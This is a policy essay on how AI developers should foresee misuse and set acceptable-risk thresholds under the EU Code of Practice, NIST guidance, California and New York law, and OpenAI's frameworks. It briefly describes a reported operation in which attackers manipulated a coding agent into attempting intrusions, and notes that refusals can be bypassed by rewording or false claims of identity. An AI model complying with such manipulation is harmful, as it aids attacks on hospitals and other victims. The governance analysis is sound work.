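Suppose a developer that employs only software engineers is about to release a model that can operate other programs by itself. If only the developer's own knowledge counts, its list of foreseeable misuses might contain ransomware and fraudulent emails. A competent competitor would have consulted someone who knows industrial equipment and added attacks on pumping stations. A government with classified reports might add a particular foreign service that is studying a particular make of pump. "Reasonably" best fits what the competent competitor would foresee, because that standard requires ordinary care but not knowledge of secrets. If the developer happens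 to know more than its competitors, perhaps from its users' activity, it should have to use that knowledge too.

The list also depends on the date. NIST asks for it before training, while the Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market and again when there is reason to think the old one no longer holds. If a developer trains a model in January and releases it in September, an attack that researchers describe in June belongs in the Code's assessment but not on NIST's list. Developers also have to decide how far ahead to look. Measure 4.2 covers risks that will "soon" be unacceptable but doesn't define the word. A developer that reads it as a few weeks can ignore threats that depend on next year's tools. The Code's regular review of a developer's safety framework covers the next 12 months, which would be a sensible minimum here too.

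Whether a misuse is reasonably foreseeable depends most on how detailed its description is. Everyone can foresee that somebody will use a capable model for a cyberattack, but that is too general for testers to work with. If developers had to predict which employee would open which email, their list of foreseeable misuses would be empty. NIST's threat profiles fall in between, which seems the right level for a threat model because a tester can act on it.

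The Code leaves the developer to decide how far to search for threats, which matters because some are harder to find than others. A web search will turn up attacks that made the news. A literature review adds methods that researchers have demonstrated, and interviews with investigators may add attacks that victims kept quiet about.

### Crimes by third parties in negligence law

Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling a third party to cause harm, even deliberate harm, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, if a landlord leaves the street door unlocked after a series of burglaries and an intruder attacks a tenant, the landlord can't avoid liability just because the intruder chose to commit a crime. States may well differ in how they apply this rule to AI developers.

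Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer might enable misuse by releasing a model with inadequate protection or by failing to stop outsiders or its own staff from stealing the model.

Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts may consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case: when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. At each stage, the injured person has a reason to describe the risk broadly and the defendant has a reason to describe it narrowly. For example, a tenant attacked by an intruder would say that an unlocked door lets in violent people, while the landlord would say that nobody could have expected the attacker to come in disguised as a plumber.

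Abungu wants courts to accept the broad description when they decide whether a duty exists. They would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous AI agents may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and would leave the details of the case to the two later stages. He argues that developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, so they shouldn't escape liability because of that unpredictability. He also cites Herbosch, who argues that a developer can be liable if a reasonable AI developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

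This is a proposal for reform, and it covers only personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. Abungu acknowledges that others find it unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI were unforeseeable, and that two judges might disagree about the same accident.

Two ideas from negligence law apply well to threat modelling: a criminal's free choice doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility, and the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, regardless of what the actual developer foresaw.

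The courts' preference for broad categories works poorly for threat models. A court starts from an injury that has already happened and asks whether that kind of injury was to be expected. A developer writing a threat model has no injury to start from, and it can't work out what to test from "someone may misuse this for a cyberattack", a category the Code already names. A developer could therefore lose a lawsuit over an attack whose details it had reasonably failed to predict, or win every lawsuit with a threat model too general to be useful.

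### Hard cases

Suppose an engineering journal describes how false maintenance messages can make a common type of pump destroy itself. The article doesn't mention AI, and only a few hundred specialists read it. A developer's model can now write such messages for any pump whose manual is online.

The developer should have foreseen this if a competent review of the literature on industrial safety would have found the article. It has to assess the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it has good reason to search that literature. Its best defence is that someone also had to connect the article with the model's abilities, but threat modelling is meant to make such connections. The developer has a stronger defence if the article came out a week before release, or in a journal that even specialists seldom read.

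It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for omitting a threat known only to intelligence agencies, because ordinary searching would not reveal it.

Governments can make a threat foreseeable to a developer by telling the developer about it. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. Once an official has warned a developer that a foreign service is studying a certain type of pump, the threat is foreseeable for that developer, even if its competitors have heard nothing. A developer that turns down a briefing shouldn't be better off than one that attends. Developers can also foresee that there are threats they haven't heard of. They can't write scenarios for those threats, but they have a reason to leave a wider safety margin.

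State use of AI agents is a threat that became easier to foresee within a few months. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Fortune (2025), the group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into attempting to infiltrate about 30 targets around the world. Anthropic said the attackers used AI to carry out the attacks as well as to advise on them.

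A developer that released a model in early August 2025 could have foreseen much of this. NIST had published its example of a nation state that automates vulnerability discovery in January. In July, the Code had mentioned automated vulnerability discovery and "attack scaling" under cyber offence, and had listed the ability to operate autonomously as a source of risk. A state using a model to speed up its intrusions clearly belonged on the list. It is less clear that the list had to include a state handing most of the work to an agent, since there was little public evidence of anyone doing so. A company that sold a coding agent had more reason to consider that possibility than one that sold a chatbot.

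More evidence appeared at the end of August. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists a New York University article about research showing that language models could carry out complete ransomware attacks autonomously, and an earlier Anthropic report on a separate, human-directed attack involving Claude. By September a competent developer could have foreseen the threat from this evidence, although neither item, as listed, concerned a state.

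Anthropic knew about the operation from mid-September 2025 but did not publish its findings until 13 November, so its competitors may not have known about it in those two months. During that time the scenario was an established fact for Anthropic and a reasonable guess for other developers. After publication, no developer of a comparable agent could plausibly leave it out of an assessment. Anthropic called the operation a "fundamental shift", which a competitor might quote as proof that nobody had expected it. That would help to explain why an assessment from August 2025 omitted the scenario, but not why one from 2026 did. In September 2026 Anthropic published a further report on misuse, which an online catalogue of malware research tags with 37 of the company's labels for threat groups.

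### Whether a developer that looks less foresees less

If the law counted only the misuse a developer actually foresaw, the easiest way to comply would be to avoid interviews and reading, since a developer that does neither will foresee very little.

The standard is usually read as objective. "Foreseeable" means that someone could have foreseen the harm, and "reasonably" sets how much effort can be expected of them. A developer that never read an engineering journal article describing the harm is in the same position as one that read it and ignored it, provided that a careful developer would have found it. The Code supports this reading by requiring developers to search for information and to run open-ended tests of the model for unexpected behaviour.

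The reply is correct as an interpretation but harder to apply. An official can show that a developer missed a published article by producing the article. It is much harder to show that another month of testing would have revealed a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, because only the developer had the model. The standard is also weaker if the whole industry searches too little, although a court can still find that an entire trade fell short, as Judge Hand did with the tugboats.

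Liability may make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan, who largely defends negligence law, warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An employee's memo predicting an attack is good evidence that the company foresaw it, and a company can avoid creating such evidence by not investigating. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credible neutral experts need the power to make sure that developers investigate properly before harm occurs.

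### The "similarly safe or safer model" route

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer that foresees less risk may also have less to do. The appendix reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one whose risks are already acceptable. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk.

1. It chooses a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report on it already at the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if it built the model itself. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.
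2. It identifies the new model's systemic risks, which includes writing scenarios. It can continue only if it does "not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
3. It runs light but at least state-of-the-art benchmarks. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from negligible error and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
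4. It checks whether any known difference between the models, for instance in their design, abilities or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.
5. It justifies all this in its report to the AI Office.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't need to get an independent outside evaluation of the model for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it also doesn't need to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. CSET regrets the limits on publication because they reduce public scrutiny.

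The idea behind the route is sensible. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company has shown that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, repeating all the work for each of them would add little.

Step 2 is the easiest to abuse because it refers to what signatories themselves foresee, whereas step 4 refers to what "could be reasonably foreseen". On a literal reading, a developer that foresees nothing passes step 2 automatically. The Code's emphasis on purpose counts against that reading. So does the requirement to identify risks first, since a careless search wouldn't support a claim about what the developer could reasonably foresee. Even so, the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty about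 the reference model, the benchmarks and the known differences, but not about scenarios.

Suppose a new model matches the reference model on every benchmark but costs a tenth as much to run. A gang that could afford to attack one company with the old model could now attack ten. A developer that thinks only about what the model can do would see no new scenario and pass steps 2 and 3. It should still fail at step 4, because it knows the price, and the lower cost is a reasonable ground to believe that the risk has increased. Separately, the benchmarks prevent a developer from using the route for a clearly more capable model, however few scenarios it foresees, so a reference model from before July 2025 is of little use for the most advanced models of 2026.

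A developer might also try to improve its models in small steps, comparing each model with the one before it and treating every gain as minor. The Code seems to prevent this for newer models, though not explicitly, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment and a model that took the lighter route has skipped parts of it.

New evidence about attackers affects the reference model's status more than the comparison itself. If a developer released a small coding model in December 2025 and compared it with a larger one it had assessed that August, Anthropic's November report would have made intrusion by state-run agents a realistic scenario for both. The scenario would not be "materially different" for the new model, so step 2 would not rule out the comparison. But the report might give reasonable grounds to believe that the larger model's risks were no longer acceptable,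 in which case it could no longer serve as a reference. The developer would then have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the small model in the meantime, although Measure 4.2 might if the small model's own risks had become unacceptable.

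## "Severe harm" and acceptable risk

A developer that has foreseen a route to harm still has to decide whether the harm would be bad enough to plan for, and how unlikely it must be before the model can go on sale. Official texts often merge these two questions in the word "risk". NIST and the AI Act both define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

A "serious risk" can mean a fairly likely small disaster or a very unlikely large one. A one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 20 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 2,000 both equal two expected deaths. A developer might reasonably rely on the police to limit the smaller attack but withhold its model because of the larger one. To distinguish between them, it has to consider severity and likelihood separately.

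### How much harm counts

NIST's draft covers models that perform well at tasks posing a "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Its examples range from biological weapons to non-consensual sexual images of real people, so a harm can evidently be serious without killing anyone. The AI Act requires a "significant impact" on the EU market and also gives no figure.

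California and New York have put numbers in their laws. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

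An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York originally used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced that term with California's. The change from 100 to 50 suggests that legislators negotiated the number rather than deriving it from evidence about attacks.

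Developers also set their own figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, uses the much lower figures of 50 fatalities or $1 billion.

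A hypothetical attack illustrates the differences. A ransomware gang uses a model to shut down hospital computers across a region, 200 patients die, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

| Text | Harm that counts | The hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | "Serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Almost certainly counts, though no figure settles it |
| EU AI Act | "Significant impact" on the EU market, from effects that can spread at scale | Probably counts if the hospitals are in the EU |
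| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving listed conduct by the model | Exceeds both figures, but counts only if the model's conduct is on the list |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures and nearly the same list | Same result as in California |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Doesn't count |
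| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident | Counts |

The attack's death toll is four times California's threshold but no more than a tenth of the threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An employee who asks whether the company plans for an attack of this size could be told yes or no, depending on which document a colleague checks.

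The older definition, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was vaguer and probably broader. It covered risks that could lead to the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and 200 people are many on any ordinary reading. Replacing "many" with "thousands" made the definition clearer but also excluded the hospital attack. Asking for numbers in place of vague words therefore carries a risk when developers supply the numbers, because they can choose high ones.

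The high figure matters less than it seems, because OpenAI mainly uses it to decide which capabilities to track. One condition for tracking an area is that at least one plausible threat model there would involve severe harm. Cybersecurity qualifies because of the worst attacks, and safeguards against those should also obstruct a gang that attacks hospitals. The definition matters more in an area where the worst plausible attack would kill a few hundred people. No threat model there would meet the definition, so OpenAI wouldn't have to track the area under this framework.

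### When the model's conduct matters more than the death toll

California's figures apply only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York's list is similar, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it counts evasion only if the evasion shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

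This list leaves out a common kind of misuse. If members of the gang ask a model to find a flaw in the hospitals' software and then break in themselves, the model has acted under human direction and hasn't helped with a listed weapon, so the 200 deaths would fall outside the definition. If the gang gives an AI agent the names of the hospitals and leaves it to work overnight, the same deaths would probably be covered.

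A court might decide that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful", since oversight is supposed to prevent harm. But the text doesn't require the human to have good intentions, and a developer could plausibly claim that the gang's close involvement takes the case outside the law. The state-sponsored operation that Anthropic reported in 2025 would be a borderline case, because people directed it while an agent did much of the work. This gap doesn't exist for chemical or biological weapons, because there the law covers expert-level help to a person.

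The figures also leave open which harms to add up. The gang might attack 40 hospitals over three months, with five deaths and $50 million in damage at each. Together the attacks would exceed both of California's figures, but none would come close if each counted as a separate incident. The definition doesn't specify when linked attacks count as one incident. The damage total is also uncertain, because the law counts damage to or loss of property, and income lost from cancelled operations may not be property. The Preparedness Framework's "economic damage" would include that lost income.

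A developer can accidentally change a figure when it copies the law into its own documents. California's law counts serious injuries, while the summary in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only fatalities. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and blinded 300 would meet the law's figure but not the summary's. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since the summary introduces the figure with "including" and OpenAI elsewhere adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. A threat modeller who worked from the summary might still leave out such an attack.

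Developers have to apply all these definitions before any attack has happened, when nobody knows how many people it would kill. A developer may think that a shutdown of hospital computers would kill between 5 and 500 people. California's law then requires it to decide whether there is a "material" risk of more than 50 deaths, but the law doesn't define how probable a "material" risk is, so even the most precise figure for severity depends on an undefined word about likelihood.

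### How likely the harm may be

NIST lets each developer decide what likelihood of harm is acceptable. Practice 2.1 suggests considering a model's risk in the context of "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect legal obligations, and Practice 5.3 suggests recording why a release falls within them. Neither practice sets an upper limit on those tolerances. One company could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model contributes to something like the hospital attack, and another one in twenty, and both could truthfully record that their releases were within tolerance.

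A developer can also raise its risk tolerance over time. NIST lists "increases in expected benefits" among the factors that may affect it, but doesn't explain whose benefits count. Under that wording, a developer could justify accepting a greater chance of an attack by pointing to faster medical research, which would benefit patients, or to higher sales, which would mainly benefit the developer.

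Under the draft, a developer that can't manage a risk adequately should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed", so a developer that considers a delay and decides against it has still followed the advice. NIST's advice on theft is firmer. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, NIST recommends developing it only once the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and adjusting or halting development if that risk grows.

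NIST also suggests that developers consider leaving a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk they estimate and the risk the model may really pose. The buffer could allow for what attackers learn after release, including new ways around the safeguards. NIST recommends a larger margin for more severe or less certain harms. This advice is sensible but optional, since the glossary describes the margin as one that a developer "may choose to leave".

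When each developer sets its own risk tolerance, the combined risk can be one that nobody chose. If ten developers each accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of a hospital attack, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The Code requires a signatory to judge the overall risk from its own model as well as each separate risk. Neither text recommends or requires that a developer count the risks from its competitors' models, although patients are exposed to all of them.

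### Measure 4.1 and its tiers

Measure 4.1 of the Code gives signatories a more definite procedure. For each systemic risk, they define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for cyber offence or the three other risks that every signatory must assess.

Signatories must then describe how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. Under Measure 1.1, their frameworks must also describe in broad terms the safeguards each tier would require. For risks with tiers, the framework must estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This estimate gives the AI Office some warning, and a developer that expects a much more dangerous model within a year can't easily claim later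 that the model took it by surprise.

However, the Code doesn't specify how far apart the tiers must be. Suppose a model can already automate attacks on small clinics, and the developer defines the next tier as the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help. This definition meets the requirement to include a tier the model hasn't reached, but the model could become far more dangerous before it triggered any new safeguards.

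Tiers based on capability also don't measure likelihood. A test might show that a model can automate an attack on a well-defended hospital, but the chance that someone will use it that way also depends on how many gangs want to, how often they get past the safeguards, and what other tools they have. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability of harm, but the Code lets them leave those estimates out of their tiers. A signatory can therefore complete the procedure without stating the highest probability of 200 deaths that it would accept.

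The Code makes the safety margin compulsory. The margin must account for possible improvements in the model after testing, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that attackers may get around. Samwald and colleagues mention the accuracy of similar past assessments as one consideration, which a developer could use to calculate the margin. If it estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of the hospital attack, but its previous estimates were typically three times too low, it should work with 3 per cent. With a limit of 2 per cent, the model would pass without the margin but fail with it. But the developer also chooses the limit, and with a limit of 4 per cent the model would pass even with the margin.

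Whether the AI Office could object to 4 per cent depends on what "acceptable" means, and Measure 4.1 doesn't define it. A risk can't be acceptable merely because it meets the developer's own criteria. Signatories must explain how their use of the criteria "ensures" that risks are acceptable, and that explanation would be pointless if meeting the criteria were enough. The AI Office could therefore reject a limit as too high. Recital (g), which recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, would support a rejection where the evidence is poor. However, the Code doesn't give the Office an alternative figure to propose.

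### How OpenAI applies the tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model substantially increases small organisations' abilities, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single instruction. The hospital attack would probably require a Tier 2 model, depending on how well the hospitals had protected themselves.

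OpenAI builds some caution into its findings. It treats the abilities that appear in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to make the model do more. It also reports that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a useful margin because inconclusive tests then lead to more safeguards.

The decision still depends on what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI won't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the published document doesn't give those levels. An outsider can learn roughly what a Tier 2 model does, but not how large a chance of 200 deaths OpenAI would accept.

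The document has a more obvious gap on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which tiers are compulsory. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and lists no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand, which may well be true of political influence campaigns that only become visible in use. The full framework that goes to the AI Office might contain tiers that the summary omits. If it doesn't, OpenAI has not done what Measure 4.1 requires, even if its reasons are good.

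### When a developer has to stop

Measure 4.2 is strict once a signatory has determined whether a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found them acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must ensure that they are before proceeding. The required actions include withholding, restricting or recalling the model "as necessary", adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

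Measure 4.2 is much firmer than NIST's advice to consider a delay. A signatory that found a 3 per cent risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would plainly have broken its commitment. But the measure takes effect only when a signatory finds its own risk unacceptable, or can foresee doing so, and a developer with lenient criteria may never do either.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its stopping points on capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For Critical models, the April 2025 version commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the required standard. An outsider could check this commitment more easily than a finding about acceptable risk, because tests can show whether a model finds and exploits unknown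 flaws. They would still need to know how many hardened systems count as "many" and whether the new safeguards are good enough.

### Who sets the limit, and whether it can move

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations on the Code, argues that all systemic risks are unacceptable. It says commercial actors should not decide otherwise, because governments and courts protect the public from these dangers, and it warns of a "sliding scale effect" if companies make the decision. Since the Code now includes the concept of acceptable systemic risk, ALLAI wants developers to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite its risk.

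The claim that no systemic risk is acceptable goes too far. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help its engineers repair them and help a gang exploit them, and no safeguard will stop every gang. If any remaining risk were unacceptable, developers would have to withhold nearly every capable model, including ones that made hospitals safer overall. ALLAI itself calls the Code a broadly positive step.

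ALLAI's argument about who should set the limit is stronger. The developer receives the revenue from a release, while patients bear much of the risk and have no say in the limit. Requiring evidence of public benefit, as ALLAI requests, would also help. NIST lets expected benefits affect a developer's risk tolerance without asking for proof of them, and Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits.

CSET (2025) accepts that developers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves, but sees a safeguard in the timing. It argues that because signatories define their criteria beforehand, they "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". This would be a clear improvement on the earlier practice CSET describes, in which companies almost never defined an acceptable level of risk and had wide discretion over releases. A company that has already announced a launch date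 has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable.

Signatories write their own frameworks and can revise them. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Measure 1.3 requires updates "as appropriate", with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and Measure 1.4 gives the signatory five business days to send the new version to the AI Office. Measure 1.3 doesn't repeat the two-week rule.

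On a literal reading, a developer could get bad test results on a Monday, raise its limit on Wednesday, release the model on Friday and send the amended framework to the AI Office the following Wednesday. A stricter reading, which better fits the rule's purpose, would apply the two-week rule to amended frameworks too. Even then, the developer might have had its test results for a month before it changed the limit. It would have to fix its criteria before release, but fixing them would do most good before it saw the evidence.

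Changing a risk limit would at least leave a record. The signatory has to justify the new limit, explain the amendment, and write a report before release on why the model's risks are acceptable. California also requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. If a signatory raised a limit from 2 to 4 per cent in the same week that it estimated a model's risk at 3 per cent, an official could ask whether it had raised the limit to allow the release. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin point out in *GPAI Code of Practice*, a shorter version of ALLAI's analysis, that the Code doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, so the answer might come too late. CSET is right that the Code makes it harder to change a limit quietly, but wrong that signatories cannot change it.

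OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite shows how far a company's tolerance for risk can move. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", but after the rewrite it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Some of this may be a change of labels, since "High" in the 2025 version describes what a model can do before safeguards. The rewrite came before the Code, so OpenAI didn't have to justify it under Measure 4.1.

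Fortune also reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's release could therefore allow OpenAI to release a model it would otherwise have held back, without any amendment to its framework. If several developers adopted the same condition, the least cautious of them could loosen the limit for all the others.

To rely on such a condition under the Code, a signatory would have to justify how it ensures that risks are acceptable. It could argue that its model adds little danger once gangs can use a rival's. That argument depends on gangs being able to use the rival's model as easily as the signatory's, and it doesn't show that the risk from the rival's model was acceptable.

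## The case for leaving the terms open

Officials have a serious case for leaving the terms open, although letting developers set their own limits on risk has obvious dangers. They can argue that models change faster than official texts, that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well, and that developers know their models best. They can add that fixed lists encourage developers to do only what is listed, and that an open standard can become stricter without an amendment. All five claims are at least partly true, but most of them support open wording better than they support letting developers make the final decision on its meaning.

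### Models change faster than texts

The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles about every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced that too. The tasks become almost three times as long in a year at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second.

OpenAI's ratings also moved quickly. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. A company that wrote its threat model in February might have assumed that AI able to attack well-defended systems unaided was still years away.

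Official texts are slow to write by comparison. The Code's chairs say their work took nine months, in the statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it would almost quadruple in that time.

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a policy paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, recommends keeping most technical details, such as thresholds and evaluation metrics, out of primary legislation because AI changes quickly. But it would delegate those details to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities", so officials would still settle them, in documents that are easier to amend. The pace of change is a good reason to keep a test out of statute, but not to leave it undefined everywhere.

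Some parts of a threat model also change more slowly than others. A ransomware gang still has to find a flaw, break in and collect a payment, whichever model it uses. Officials could describe the gang and its chain of tasks and leave the developer to reassess how much each new model helps. Attackers change too, as the operation Anthropic reported in 2025 showed, so officials would still have to revise the description. Some specific wording does last, however. In 2026, OpenAI could still use the High and Critical thresholds from its April 2025 framework because they describe what a model can do and don't depend on one test.

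### Nobody can yet measure misuse risk well

NIST's January 2025 draft lists seven challenges in managing misuse risk. The last column of the table adds the problem each could cause for an official trying to write a fixed requirement.

| Challenge | NIST's explanation | Trouble for a fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Models are general purpose | People can use them in fields and systems the developer never considered | A list of uses would miss some |
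| The model is only one element of the risk | Harm often also needs equipment, distribution or other work in the physical world | A limit on capability could hold back a model that adds little danger |
| Dangerous capabilities are hard to predict | More data, computing power or parameters (a model's adjustable values) can improve performance, but their link to misuse is uncertain | A threshold based on size would include harmless models and miss dangerous ones |
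| Attackers are hard to imitate | Testers may lack an attacker's time and resources, and realistic tests can be dangerous or unethical | Any acceptable test would be milder than the attack |
| Results may not carry over to real situations | Performance on one task may not predict performance on a related one | Passing the test might prove little |
| Expertise is scarce | Specialists may closely guard information about chemical and biological weapons | The official might not know what to require |
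| Safeguards are brittle | A model that refuses a harmful request will often comply once someone rewords it | A required safeguard might soon stop working |

NIST also accepts, in a footnote, that the state of the science may make some of its objectives hard to achieve fully, and that its practices may then only help a developer get closer to them. Given these limits, an official who required one particular test could easily pick a bad one. If the test consisted of 500 harmful questions about hospital networks, a developer could train its model to refuse all of them, and a gang could still get the same answers by claiming to be the hospital's own engineers.

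If officials can't measure how well a safeguard works, neither can developers, so a developer's statement that its safeguard is adequate has no better basis than an official's rule would have. Poor measurement is at least as strong a reason for wide safety margins as for giving developers discretion. Developers are also short of expertise, which weakens the case for relying on their judgment.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is much easier to assess whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices in advance. This seems right for large mistakes. An official who couldn't write a general rule for attack scenarios could still notice that a developer had assumed attackers give up after one refusal. The argument is less convincing for close calls, such as whether a red team with two weeks adequately represents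 a gang with six months, because the official would need much the same knowledge to judge the developer's answer as to write the rule.

The immaturity of evaluation science can also serve as an argument against outside checks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to encourage external assessment but not require it, because the field is young and has few qualified assessors. If officials accepted this argument as well as the one for open terms, developers would choose their own methods and avoid outside review, both because nobody knows the right method.

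### Developers know their models best

A model's initial developer knows it best and, as NIST points out, can reduce its risks before other companies build products on it. Schuett and colleagues add that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more than other research institutions can, and can give them unrestricted access to models. Developers have also invented many of the safety methods now in use.

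One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on this method. By 2024 some research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be more effective. If an official had made the older method compulsory in 2023, companies would have had little reason to develop the newer one.

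But a developer can know its model well without knowing the model's attackers, and NIST's second draft gives other organisations a role in managing misuse. Government agencies can study sensitive threats in classified settings, and outside evaluators can develop ways to include evidence of real harm in risk assessments.

A developer can reply that it can hire investigators and that it sees some attackers directly. Anthropic learned of the state-sponsored operation in 2025 because the attackers were using its own tool. However, a developer's user records reveal only the attackers who use its service and whom it detects. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to let it decide how much its model would help with each task in a threat profile, but a much weaker reason to let it decide which attackers exist and how much harm they could do.

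Developers may also know how to interpret a vague term well but lack the motive to do so. Schuett and colleagues accept that market pressure will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, but they are unsure whether this is a reason to prefer rules to principles, because companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for ways around a rule.

### A fixed list can become a ceiling

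Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example, shows how a company can game a precise rule. The company fitted cars with software that recognised official tests and cut emissions during them. If officials named ten attack scenarios, an AI developer could similarly train its model to refuse those ten while neglecting any others. An honest developer might also neglect the others, because it had spent its budget on the ten.

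According to *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another industry paper in the lobby register, a draft of the Code called for companies to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. The paper objected that this would lock in current methods of risk assessment and discourage automated ones. The objection is fair, since a company that automated half its tests could find more dangers and still miss its quota of hours.

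Detailed requirements can also fit badly from the start. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the AI Act for process rules that cover too much and too little at once, citing a requirement that suits credit scoring but not moderating online platforms. Misuse threat models vary less between sectors, because the same gang may attack a bank and a hospital in much the same way.

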